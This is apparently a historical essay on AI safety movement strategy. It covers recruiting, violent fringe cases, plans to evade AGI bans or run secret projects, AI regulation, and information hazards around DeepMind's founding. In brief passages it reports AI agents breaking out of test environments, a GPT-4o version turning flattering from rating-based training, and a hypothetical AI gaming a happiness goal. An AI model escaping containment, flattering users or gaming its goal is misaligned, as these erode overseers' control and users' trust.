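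The centre had learned this from "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, discussed the complications in a 15-page philosophy paper. A newspaper reduced the idea to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Anybody who joined because of that headline would have found a movement somewhat different from the one they expected. Vaughan was unsure how seriously to take another worry, that repeated simplification would gradually turn effective altruism into something much like ordinary charity. The EA Forum's *Value of movement growth* describes a related way of losing control of the movement, in which many people with particular interests join quickly and slowly redirect it towards those interests.

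80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, struggled to correct a misunderstanding about its views. It had promoted earning to give partly because it brought easy publicity, and years later many people still thought this was its main recommendation, despite several statements that most people should do something else. The charity uses its own experience as a cautionary example in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, which Wiblin and Lempel first published in 2018.

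A warning about AI may lose less than career advice does when it is simplified. A headline saying that AI could kill everybody leaves out the reasoning but keeps the conclusion, which might be enough for a voter. A future researcher needs the reasoning but can look it up after reading the headline. The fidelity model is most persuasive when people will act on the short version alone.

80,000 Hours applied similar caution directly to AI. It called a field "fragile" if, for instance, the field had no established reputation and no good way to tell whether its work was succeeding, and it thought AI policy might be the riskiest field it recommended. Even mediocre but otherwise harmless work can damage such a field, because outsiders judge the whole field by a typical example. A scholar with five excellent papers looks less impressive after adding ten that no journal would take. A good student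 who reads one of the weaker papers first may never read the others.

The article also explains Bostrom's "unilateralist's curse", which applies even if the new recruits are as sensible as the old ones. Imagine a harmful project that any member of a group can carry out alone, such as publishing dangerous information. If each of n people has an independent probability q of wrongly thinking it a good idea, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

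1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each person has a 5 per cent chance of misjudgement, at least one person will misjudge 40 per cent of the time in a group of ten, and 99 per cent of the time in a group of a hundred. 80,000 Hours recommends that people hold back when most others in their field disagree. A small group whose members know one another can probably follow that rule more easily than a crowd that learned about the problem from television. But the formula applies only to things one person can do alone, so a thousand extra people writing to their representatives do not create the same danger.

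Some people within effective altruism thought this caution had gone too far. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors on EA movement growth*, a collection of views the charity does not necessarily share, one contributor says the movement should aim for "100% of everybody". The contributor complains that hardly any philanthropists outside the movement had heard of it, and says it was a mistake that the movement's main conference had shrunk over the previous four years.

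### How people entered the field

Some evidence suggests that selective recruiting supplied a large share of the useful people, as it should have if Muehlhauser was right. In 2020, a group of 217 people who were doing, or might do, work to protect humanity's long-term future described how they had first encountered effective altruism or related ideas. Less Wrong and the Harry Potter novel had introduced a larger share of them than of effective altruists in general. Another person, often a friend, had been involved in 36 per cent of cases. Half of the 217 had been 20 or younger at the time.

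But some had arrived through Wait But Why, a popular blog that published a long illustrated post about superintelligence. The survey covered only people whom specialists had already picked out as promising, so it left out everyone who had read the same novel or blog and done nothing. It can show that a route produced some good recruits, but not how many unsuitable people came with them, and Muehlhauser's argument depends on the ratio of good recruits to unsuitable ones.

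Interviews with AI safety researchers suggest something similar. Everyone interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* knew at least something about effective altruism or the rationality movement around Less Wrong, and most were active in one or both. An interviewer who found people through those movements would have got this result even if many other researchers had never heard of them. Almost all the interviewees had completed a doctorate, were working on one, or had dropped out of one. When asked what reading had influenced them, three people mentioned Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* and three mentioned the writing on 80,000 Hours, a free website.

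Video has also drawn people in. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers, surveyed people interested in the field. One of the organisers, commenting on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, estimated from the timing of the replies that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube. These people had done more than watch a video, though answering a survey is much easier than doing good research.

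The most successful routes were therefore often public but long. Anyone could read the Harry Potter novel for free, and its huge audience included many people with no connection to MIRI. Like Bostrom's book and Miles's videos, it required more patience than a pamphlet or a news story. This supports Muehlhauser's belief that the form of a message affects who responds. It less strongly supports avoiding mass audiences, since a newspaper article could have pointed readers to any of these works.

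The field grew from a handful of full-time workers in 2010 to roughly a thousand by 2025, with much of the growth after *Superintelligence* and again after ChatGPT. The later arrivals produced much of the field's practical work, which is evidence against the fear that a large influx of newcomers was bound to ruin the research. In a 2017 paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better, and companies later used this method to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, had been writing on Less Wrong for years, so he is a success for selective recruiting. Bengio did not come to the field that way. Advances in AI changed his mind in 2023, and he then chaired an international scientific report on AI safety that some thirty governments supported.

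The field's later growth is an imperfect test of what would have happened in 2005. By 2017 the field offered paid jobs and had managers who could reject applicants, so newcomers had to be hired before they could do much harm. Some able recruits also founded companies that compete to build AGI, and people who consider this a disaster will not count those recruits as successes.

Selective recruiting also had drawbacks. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a survey of 17 experts in the field, being "too insular" and putting people off with strange or extreme views were among the most common answers to a question about the movement's mistakes, though the participants did not reach a consensus. Recruiting people who enjoy a million words of one man's essays tends to bring in people with similar tastes, who may all miss the same objection. Muehlhauser called this filter "able to think", but in the same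 sentence he added the more modest "interest in improving one's thinking", which is more accurate because many people who think well have never wanted to read about thinking.

### Violent followers

Recruiting people who are interested in reasoning does not ensure that they have good judgement or are stable. The clearest evidence is the Zizians, a group that major news organisations have traced to the San Francisco area's rationalist community, which grew up around Less Wrong and MIRI. In 2019 police arrested the group's alleged leader, Ziz LaSota, and three others at a protest outside a gathering of the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity closely linked to MIRI that taught reasoning skills.

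Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026) calls the Zizians "cultlike" and says they have links to six deaths. In November 2026, LaSota, the group's alleged leader, was preparing to represent herself against a federal gun charge. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reports that seven members faced charges in three states. Prosecutors accuse one of them of opening fire on David Maland, a Border Patrol agent who died in Vermont in January 2025, and another of supplying the guns.

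The Zizians came from a community that had recruited through essays and personal contact, without any mass campaign, and those methods did not keep them out. These cases do not show that worry about AI led anybody to kill, and the shooting in Vermont had no obvious connection to AI. There are also too few defendants to conclude that careful recruiting makes violence more likely.

An attack in April 2026 better fits the fear of publicity. Somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man outside the company's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. Transformer reports that he had written online about existential risk from AI and posted 34 messages on the public chat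 server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said in July 2026 that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If that is right, warnings about AI may have influenced whom he attacked more than whether he attacked anyone.

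This danger grows with the size of the audience, even if most of its members are good people. Suppose that one listener in ten million would respond to a warning with violence. An audience of 10,000 would almost certainly contain no such person, while an audience of 300 million would contain about 30. A mass campaign can screen its staff but not its audience, and to get people to demand action, it has to tell them who is responsible for the danger from AI.

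The rate probably varies by message and movement, though. Transformer points out that climate campaigners have spent decades telling the public that the stakes are existential without provoking the attacks on oil executives one might have expected. It argues that organised politics gives angry people something lawful to do, and that the attack may have been foreseeable because AI safety advocates raised the alarm before they had built a broad movement. A single case cannot show whether a movement would have helped. The man accused of the attack had already found a campaign group's chat server, so if the allegations are true, access to peaceful activists was not enough to prevent it.

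Some of the public's reaction would also have troubled the early strategists. People who worked in AI quickly condemned the attack, while Instagram and Reddit users joked about it and asked where they could contribute to bail. But many of those users seem to have been angry with billionaires in general, as they had been when a gunman killed the head of an American health insurer in 2024. They had not needed a campaign about extinction to make them angry, so AI safety advocates could not have kept them out of the argument by avoiding the press.

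## Fear of early and badly aimed regulation

People frightened by AI are far more likely to ask their governments to act than to attack anyone, and the early strategists did not expect governments to act well. Some worried that the state would stop their own project. They also expected legislators who did not understand AI to write rules that burdened careful developers while missing careless ones. If the subject became partisan, even a good rule might be impossible to pass.

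### Plans to evade a ban

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that technologies such as intelligent robots, nanotechnology and genetic engineering were too dangerous to pursue. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should stop working on them. This made him a prominent opponent of anyone who wanted to build a superhuman AI.

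Yudkowsky treated opposition of this kind as a practical problem in his 1999 plan, which he kept revising until 2001. He expected many people to dislike the Singularity, either on moral grounds or because they had picked up their reactions from *Star Trek*. He wrote that supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI and be ready to evade the regulations if they passed. He thought a complete ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. Otherwise, he expected milder measures, such as an end to government funding or a duty to disclose research.

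He had also thought of a few laws that would drive the project to Australia or, if necessary, China, but he declined to describe them. He therefore wanted to store copies of everything in several countries. The project might even have to "go underground", with anonymous programmers sending in encrypted code. He thought legislators might change their minds if they saw that a ban would only move the work abroad, but he did not count on it.

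On this view, publicity was dangerous because it could make AGI a public issue, which could lead to a ban. A ban would only worry someone who wanted the project to go ahead. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought building AI quickly might save humanity from nanotechnology. Once he saw AI itself as the main danger, he had less reason to fear a ban, and by 2023 he was calling for a halt himself. No government ever tried to stop the Singularity Institute's work, but the institute never had anything close to an AGI, so this is weak evidence of how a government would have treated a successful project.

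### The 2011 debate about secrecy

Some people outside the institute shared the worry. In *Self-improving AGI* (2011), an essay on Less Wrong, a German user with a background in psychology asked whether people should stop talking publicly about AI that could improve itself. He thought such talk did no harm yet, because outsiders took it for science fiction, but that it might provoke public outcry, political interference or violence in ten years or so, when robots were common and the idea seemed plausible. He preferred "to face apathy over antagonism".

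He argued that AGI developers had to decide whether they needed the public's consent. If they did, they would have to persuade a majority of the world's population. He thought this was hopeless, and cited polls in which around 40 per cent of Americans believed in creationism. Otherwise, they could go ahead regardless and treat public opinion only as a help or a hindrance. He chose the second course and suggested an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The project would claim to be building an AI of roughly human intelligence and keep quiet about the self-improvement.

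Another user raised three objections. First, programs contain fewer errors when more people check them, and cryptographers assume that an unpublished system is insecure. Second, a secret team that discovers a dangerous design cannot easily warn its rivals, so several teams might each know of a different fatal mistake and still make the ones their rivals had found. Third, if a project lies about its aims, nobody will believe its assurances once the lie comes out. The user added that the essay would now make its author a liability to any AGI project that took him on.

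The author accepted the first two objections and added another, that the backlash would be "absolutely fatal" if somebody leaked the truth about a secret project. This is a serious problem for his proposal, which was supposed to prevent a backlash, because a large international project would employ thousands of people who could leak.

One reader put the choice more exactly. Secrecy helps a project that is already right about everything and has all the money it needs, because outsiders can only get in its way. If the project is wrong, secrecy keeps out the people who might have noticed. Suppose that a team has a probability r of having a safe design, that outsiders would stop a safe project with probability i, and that they would catch the flaw in an unsafe one with probability e. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, secrecy is better only when

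r × i > (1 − r) × e.

A team with a 10 per cent chance of being right should work openly if outsiders would catch a flawed design more than about 6 per cent of the time, even if they would also stop half of all safe projects. Another participant pointed out that having no AI instead of a Friendly one is a much smaller loss than having an unfriendly AI instead of none. Stopping a safe project is therefore a less serious mistake than missing a flawed one, which strengthens the case for openness.

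Another participant thought that "anti-AI crazies" were a net benefit, because political pressure would slow down groups working too quickly and carelessly. The essay had assumed that public hostility would mainly hurt the good project. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about which projects it would hurt most.

The essay's score stayed close to zero, and its author complained that readers kept voting it down without rebutting it. The episode shows that the worry existed on Less Wrong, but also that many readers there did not want to deceive the public.

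### Rules that would miss the careless

Yudkowsky's plan also contains an early version of the fear of ignorant rules, in this case rules imposed by his own future board of directors. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the AI is almost ready to run and the board consists of donors who have never quite got used to the idea. They lose their nerve or start demanding "unworkable Asimov Laws", a reference to Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for keeping robots obedient. He thought people had an instinct to do something, even the wrong thing, when a great deal was at stake. Legislators would presumably have the same instinct and know less about the AI's design.

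In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign in his list of policies. He thought that if governments outlawed AI research, or academics came to regard it as irresponsible, respectable laboratories would leave the field. The most advanced project would then probably belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about safety.

He also thought waiting would make the problem harder. A ban on AI research would do little to slow progress in computer chips. Faster computers would let less skilled people build an AI, but making one Friendly would take as much skill as before. The speed of a single chip was doubling every couple of years. At that rate, someone who ignored a ten-year ban would, by its end, have chips about 32 times faster than those available when it began.

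Fear could also make people choose badly. Yudkowsky imagined a choice between two plans. The first accepts a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. The second tries to avoid all risk, but has only a 5 per cent chance of working and leaves a 90 per cent risk if it fails. The total risk of the second plan is 85.5 per cent, but a person who finds every existential risk equally unacceptable may prefer it. He expected a public panic about technology to make unworkable policies much more likely, and to discredit the idea of Friendly AI along with everything else. At best, he thought, a panic might hamper careless projects more than careful ones.

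The argument about computers assumes that governments cannot control chips. But a few companies make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. Some restricted chips have reached China anyway, but the controls still limit access to computing power, which Yudkowsky expected to keep growing.

### Hibbard's case for a political movement

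Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was the most persistent opponent of the institute's view. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called the institute's neglect of politics "a fundamental error". He quoted its prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". The institute had also said that regulation was unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make AI Friendly.

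Hibbard answered that corporations and governments, not the researchers, would decide what the most powerful AIs were for, because they would own the computers, costing billions of dollars, that the AIs ran on. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone's interests, by pressing for regulation and an agency to enforce it. He compared such regulation to the rules that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers.

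Yudkowsky replied the next day in an email discussion titled *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that very few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the problem was "people doing it by accident". He argued that a company that tried to make a superintelligent AI serve its own profits would not get what it wanted, because it would not understand the technology well enough to control it, so voters had no conflict of interest to settle. He also rejected several assumptions that he thought regulation required, including that AI would improve gradually at many organisations and that a government worker could tell from a design whether it was safe.

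His best point was that he could not write adequate rules himself. He knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researchers already understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves. Congress cannot write a safety method into law if the experts do not have one. But a government does not need a theory of Friendliness to stop people from building something that nobody knows how to make safe.

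Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome. He said no supporter of regulation had yet been able to do so. Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, but he offered a draft. Under it, any machine that could learn and could perform at least 10^15 operations per second would have "human happiness" as its only initial goal. Experts in human behaviour would train the machine to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language.

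He offered two ways to enforce this. In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines, just as only the government had been allowed to build nuclear weapons. Chips above a certain power would go only to inspected computing centres, or would shut down if someone connected too many of them without a certificate. In the looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors in their design teams. Treaties and an international agency would deal with other countries. The police could find illegal projects through informers, since an ambitious project would need many people, some of whom would quarrel.

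In the exchange that Hibbard answered on 30 May, Yudkowsky argued that a machine could satisfy the goal with a drug that made everyone euphoric, or by replacing humanity with vast numbers of tiny smiling mannequins. He said the goal would seem to work until the AI became powerful enough to do either, and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thought an intelligent machine would learn that long-term happiness depends on things like family, freedom and good health. He wrote that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute.

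Yudkowsky had the better technical argument, and a law requiring every powerful AI to maximise signs of happiness would have been a bad one. Systems that learn to please people do find shortcuts. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become overly flattering, and partly blamed its use of users' thumbs-up ratings in training.

The threshold would have become outdated too. A single Nvidia H100, a chip that companies have bought in enormous numbers since 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, the kind used in AI. Hibbard meant to exempt ordinary applications one at a time, so his inspectors would have had a great many to review. But his enforcement methods did not depend on that goal or that threshold. They relied on expensive hardware, licences and inspection, and similar ideas appear in much later proposals.

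The two men were closer on timing than their tone suggests. Hibbard wrote on 26 May that regulation at that stage would be counterproductive because nobody was close to real intelligence. He expected regulation to come decades later, when machines would begin to surprise people and politicians would "get excited". In response to the worry about careless projects, he said that regulation would hobble them too, since they would have to hide their computers and staff. Law-abiding companies, he argued, could meanwhile work with a government project that had far more money than any outlaw.

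Hibbard needed the movement in place before then because he was sure that AI would be unsafe without it. He pointed to nuclear power, where government workers inspect reactors and Americans had decided through politics to stop building new ones. Someone who feared regulation could have used the same example against him. Nuclear power may well have killed fewer people than the coal plants that supplied electricity in its place, so public fear can produce strict rules without making people safer.

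Hibbard kept making the case for years. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) complained that the institute's newer theory of Friendliness still discounted politics before the Singularity. Ahead of the first Singularity Summit, Hibbard (2006) objected in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that no speaker seemed likely to argue for regulating intelligent machines, although one, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, wanted to prohibit them. He also submitted a question for the event, *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006), asking whether the institute meant to build the first AI and have it take over the world before governments could react, and if not, who would make other developers use its design.

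A safety method protects nobody from a developer who refuses to use it, unless the first safe AI or a government stops that developer. In 2006 the institute was relying on the first safe AI to do this.

Hibbard remained part of the community despite the disagreement. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he asked again how to create a political movement for AI that benefits everyone, and praised the Summits for educating the public. That December the institute gave him a prize for a paper on AI safety and made him a research associate.

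### Becoming a party question

Participants in the 2013 discussion *MIRI strategy* worried more about who would support a law than about what it would contain. President Obama's environmental agency did well at limiting mercury but poorly at limiting carbon dioxide, and one participant thought this was because carbon had become a partisan issue and mercury had not. The comparison is suggestive, but cutting carbon emissions costs far more and affects almost every industry, so it would have been harder even without the partisanship. The expense may also be why carbon became a partisan issue. Mercury limits met opposition too, and power companies and Republican-led states took the mercury rule to the Supreme Court.

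The same participant worried about who would deliver the warning. If Greenpeace took up AI risk, a bright student at MIT might first hear of it from someone who disliked technology in general. He had seen some critics make bad arguments against genetically modified crops, and many people who thought of themselves as defenders of science respond by defending the crops, even against reasonable concerns.

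Another participant asked what harm the bad arguments had done to genetic engineering, since people entering the field still learned about its dangers. He thought that widespread worry would force universities to take AI risk seriously, and that publicity about climate change had encouraged investment in clean energy. A more cautious reader feared that an overreaction would lead to a backlash in which people dismissed AI risk, and that this would be worse than obscurity.

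By then AI risk already had a partisan ally in the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, whom nobody at the institute had been courting. He ended his 2012 book *Cowards* with a chapter on the intelligence explosion that cited papers by Muehlhauser, Salamon and Yudkowsky. *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers* (2012) reproduces the text on Less Wrong. Beck wrote that no AI anyone then knew how to build would want the same things as people, and that humanity spent more on lipstick research than on this problem. The chapter summarized the institute's views quite well, and several Less Wrong users were impressed.

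In the chapter, Beck took the warning about AI seriously and made it part of an argument for less regulation. He blamed politicians, bureaucrats and executives for trying to hold back progress, and warned that a cure for cancer would be useless if the government's drug regulator rejected it. One Less Wrong user recalled that somebody had once threatened to increase existential risk by sending right-wingers information about the Singularity. That person apparently expected them to be angry, but Beck was enthusiastic.

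A user called Jack argued that the endorsement could still do harm. Most of Beck's readers would think better of the idea because he liked it, but donors, academics and policymakers mostly despised him, and they mattered more to the institute. Jack worried that people would come to think of AI risk as one of Beck's ideas. Someone replied that Beck had published about 20 books and talked on the radio for hours a day, so his critics had better things to attack him for. Beck had also raised money for an experimental cancer treatment, and nobody seemed to associate it with him. Jack found this convincing.

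The reply was right. When AI risk became famous two years later, people associated it with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and Beck's chapter had little visible effect. A single ally from one party does not make a subject partisan if he soon moves on. Hibbard welcomed concern from opposite sides, and in 2017 he called it good news that both Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and the *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd were talking about the danger of AI controlled by elites.

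### The reports of 2016

Governments had their first good opportunity to overreact in 2016, after the publicity of 2014 and 2015 had made AI risk widely known. Musk had been suggesting regulatory oversight since 2014. In October 2016 the White House's science office published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Most people who answered its request for comments thought broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. The office preferred to adapt existing rules for particular products, such as self-driving cars, and concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy.

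The same month, a committee of Britain's House of Commons reported that it was too soon for rules covering the whole AI industry, but it wanted careful scrutiny to start at once. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a running list of his own work, Hibbard records that he sent the White House a comment calling for transparency and later criticised its report for underestimating AI's impact.

Two years of alarming headlines did not produce early general regulation in either country. Officials asked experts what to do, and most advised them to wait. The result might have been different if the experts had asked for a law. But the strategists had feared politicians who would act without understanding the subject, and these politicians were, if anything, too willing to leave it unregulated.

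### Europe's AI Act

The European Union came closer to what the strategists had feared, with a proposal that was both early and badly aimed as a way of controlling advanced AI. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The draft sorted AI systems by their use and set strict duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but it contained almost nothing about general-purpose models.

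Publicity about extinction does not explain this, because the Commission mainly wanted to protect consumers and fundamental rights, and would have done so even if the Singularity Institute had never existed. Warnings about advanced AI, along with the success of ChatGPT, helped to correct the law's focus. Campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, pressed legislators to cover general-purpose models. The final law of 2024 presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

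The law is still an imperfect fit. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments, but that some lawyers thought the law's research exemption covered such tests. If they are right, the law misses one of the most worrying things AI has done so far. But that gap would come from how legislators wrote the exemption, and more public discussion of the risk in 2021 might have led them to write it differently.

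### Laws in the American states

California's SB 1047 owed much more to publicity about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors in 2024 included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths.

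Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models could turn out to be just as dangerous. His view that the bill was badly aimed gained some support three months later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable model and said its final training run had cost less than $6 million. Still, the most capable models of the next two years came mainly from companies that spent far more than $100 million, so a rule about expensive models would have covered most of the systems that worried the bill's supporters.

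The opposition did not follow party lines. Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, opposed a bill that a Democratic state senator had written. OpenAI and several investors also opposed it, while Musk supported it.

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later, after a group of experts he had appointed recommended more transparency. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. Companies write their own frameworks, so legislators did not have to decide how to make an AI safe. This avoids the difficulty Yudkowsky raised in 2003, but a careless company can write a weak framework and follow it.

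New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which such a company could easily afford. Illinois went a little further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is the first state law to require large developers to pay for annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

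None of these laws is early by the standards of 2003. They apply to companies that already sell powerful AI to the public, and several of those companies had published safety frameworks before anyone required them to. The strategists had expected rules to burden careful developers most, but these rules mainly add paperwork for developers who were already careful and force less careful ones to disclose something. The laws leave out small companies and do little about someone who develops AI secretly or abroad, so the strategists were partly right to worry that regulation would miss careless developers.

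### Congress and the parties

Some of the federal record does look partisan. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

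But in July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure to discourage states from regulating AI. Republican governors and senators helped to defeat it, some of them because they wanted to protect children or musicians in their states. The parties have not agreed like that about carbon dioxide for a long time. The divisions over AI have often been between technology investors and nearly everyone else, which the 2013 comparison did not predict.

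Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals pending at the start of December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act, from Democratic representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some harms their models cause unintentionally, and allow limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

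These are the first American proposals that come close to Hibbard's. The evaluators would do much the same job as the inspectors he wanted in design teams, and the approval would work like one of his licences. The bills leave out the part of his draft that Yudkowsky attacked, since they do not prescribe which goal developers give an AI. Publicity about the risk clearly helped bring the bills about, but so did incidents that the companies themselves had disclosed.

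It is too soon to know whether the proposals are well aimed, and Congress may pass none of them. They are certainly not early. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, and several generations of AI models could appear in that time.

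## Fear of drawing more people into building AGI

AGI is easier to regulate when only a few organisations are trying to build it, and some early strategists feared that their own warnings would increase the number. They were worried about people who took the warnings seriously, such as investors who might decide to fund an AGI project, rather than people who dismissed them.

### How a warning can become an invitation

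Anyone who warns that AGI could wipe out humanity is also claiming that people can build it and that it will be immensely powerful. An investor may accept those claims and still think a careful company could avoid the disaster. An engineer may decide no other problem is as interesting. A government may conclude it cannot let a rival build it first. Each newcomer gives the others a reason to hurry, because a developer who expects a competitor to finish in two years cannot spend five years on safety.

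Bostrom (2011) supplied terms for this kind of harm in *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or helps someone cause it. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a "data hazard". A general idea can create an "idea hazard" even without the details. For example, a capable physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest.

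An "attention hazard" arises when somebody draws attention to an especially potent idea that is already in the open literature. Bostrom reasoned that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm and has to search for the best one, so publicly discussing the most dangerous possibilities shortens the search. He therefore thought that discussing an idea could do further harm even if it was already public.

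The risk in warning about AGI was mainly that it would draw attention to the idea. I. J. Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1965, so the Singularity Institute could not reveal it, but could persuade more people to think about it. Yudkowsky and his collaborators kept their mathematics unpublished to avoid leaking technical knowledge. This did not stop their warnings from attracting attention, and an investor could start a company without the mathematics.

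Bostrom's examples mostly involve an enemy looking for a weapon, but many of the people who went on to build AI companies wanted to do good. This makes the hazard harder to avoid, because a researcher who would never advise a terrorist might happily explain AGI to a thoughtful entrepreneur.

Secrecy could also backfire. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often lead people to infer that it must be valuable. He cited *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Yudkowsky had similarly drawn attention to Roko's post by deleting it in 2010. Bostrom even allowed that studying existential risk might do more harm than good, though he liked to believe that it did not.

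### DeepMind's first investor

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, was looking for money to build AGI with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, but few investors were interested. *Book Review*, a Substack post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, recounts that Legg took him to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. DeepMind (2019) lists a talk that Hassabis gave at the 2010 Summit on a neuroscience approach to building AGI. The Singularity Institute had thus hosted a talk by an aspiring AGI developer, and its founder had introduced him to its most important donor.

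Metz, Weise and colleagues also report in *Ego, fear and money* (2023) that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis told them he had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. At a party in Thiel's San Francisco house, he explained that the game depends on the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel invited the founders back the next day, and he and his firm invested about $2.25 million and became DeepMind's first major backer. In a 2017 talk quoted in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), Hassabis said Thiel had never invested outside the United States before.

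It is less clear that a warning about AI persuaded Thiel. The New Atlantis described him saying, on a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 Summit, that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". But *Book review*, a Less Wrong post about the same biography, reports that he invested partly because backing AGI was contrarian. By late 2012 he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, and he declined to invest more. If that account is right, earlier publicity might have made him less interested.

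The founders did not get their ambition from the institute, either. Legg has said that Kurzweil's optimistic book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* convinced him around 2000 that AGI was coming. The institute's circle added money and perhaps a sense of mission. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Suleyman said he saw no contradiction in this, since he wanted to reduce the technology's dangers, not stop it.

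Legg also used the subject to judge people. He told TIME that he would often talk about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it posed, to "see how they react to it". Many people found the idea "completely bonkers", but he thought it important to be comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the technology. Talking about the risks in this way helps identify people who can imagine AGI, and some of them will want to build it.

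Jaan Tallinn, a future co-founder of CSER who was also worried about AI, bought a stake in DeepMind later. He corrected a statement in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, explaining that his fund had joined only the second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. His money cannot have made much difference to whether DeepMind got started, but an introduction to Thiel in 2010 may have.

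### From DeepMind to OpenAI

About two years after that introduction, Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's investment fund and arranged to visit SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Over lunch there, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy them. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk was speechless because he had not thought of that danger. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

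This is a clear example of an attention hazard. Hassabis revealed nothing technical, and the possibility he mentioned had been in print for decades. He was talking privately to one man, who then put money into building AGI.

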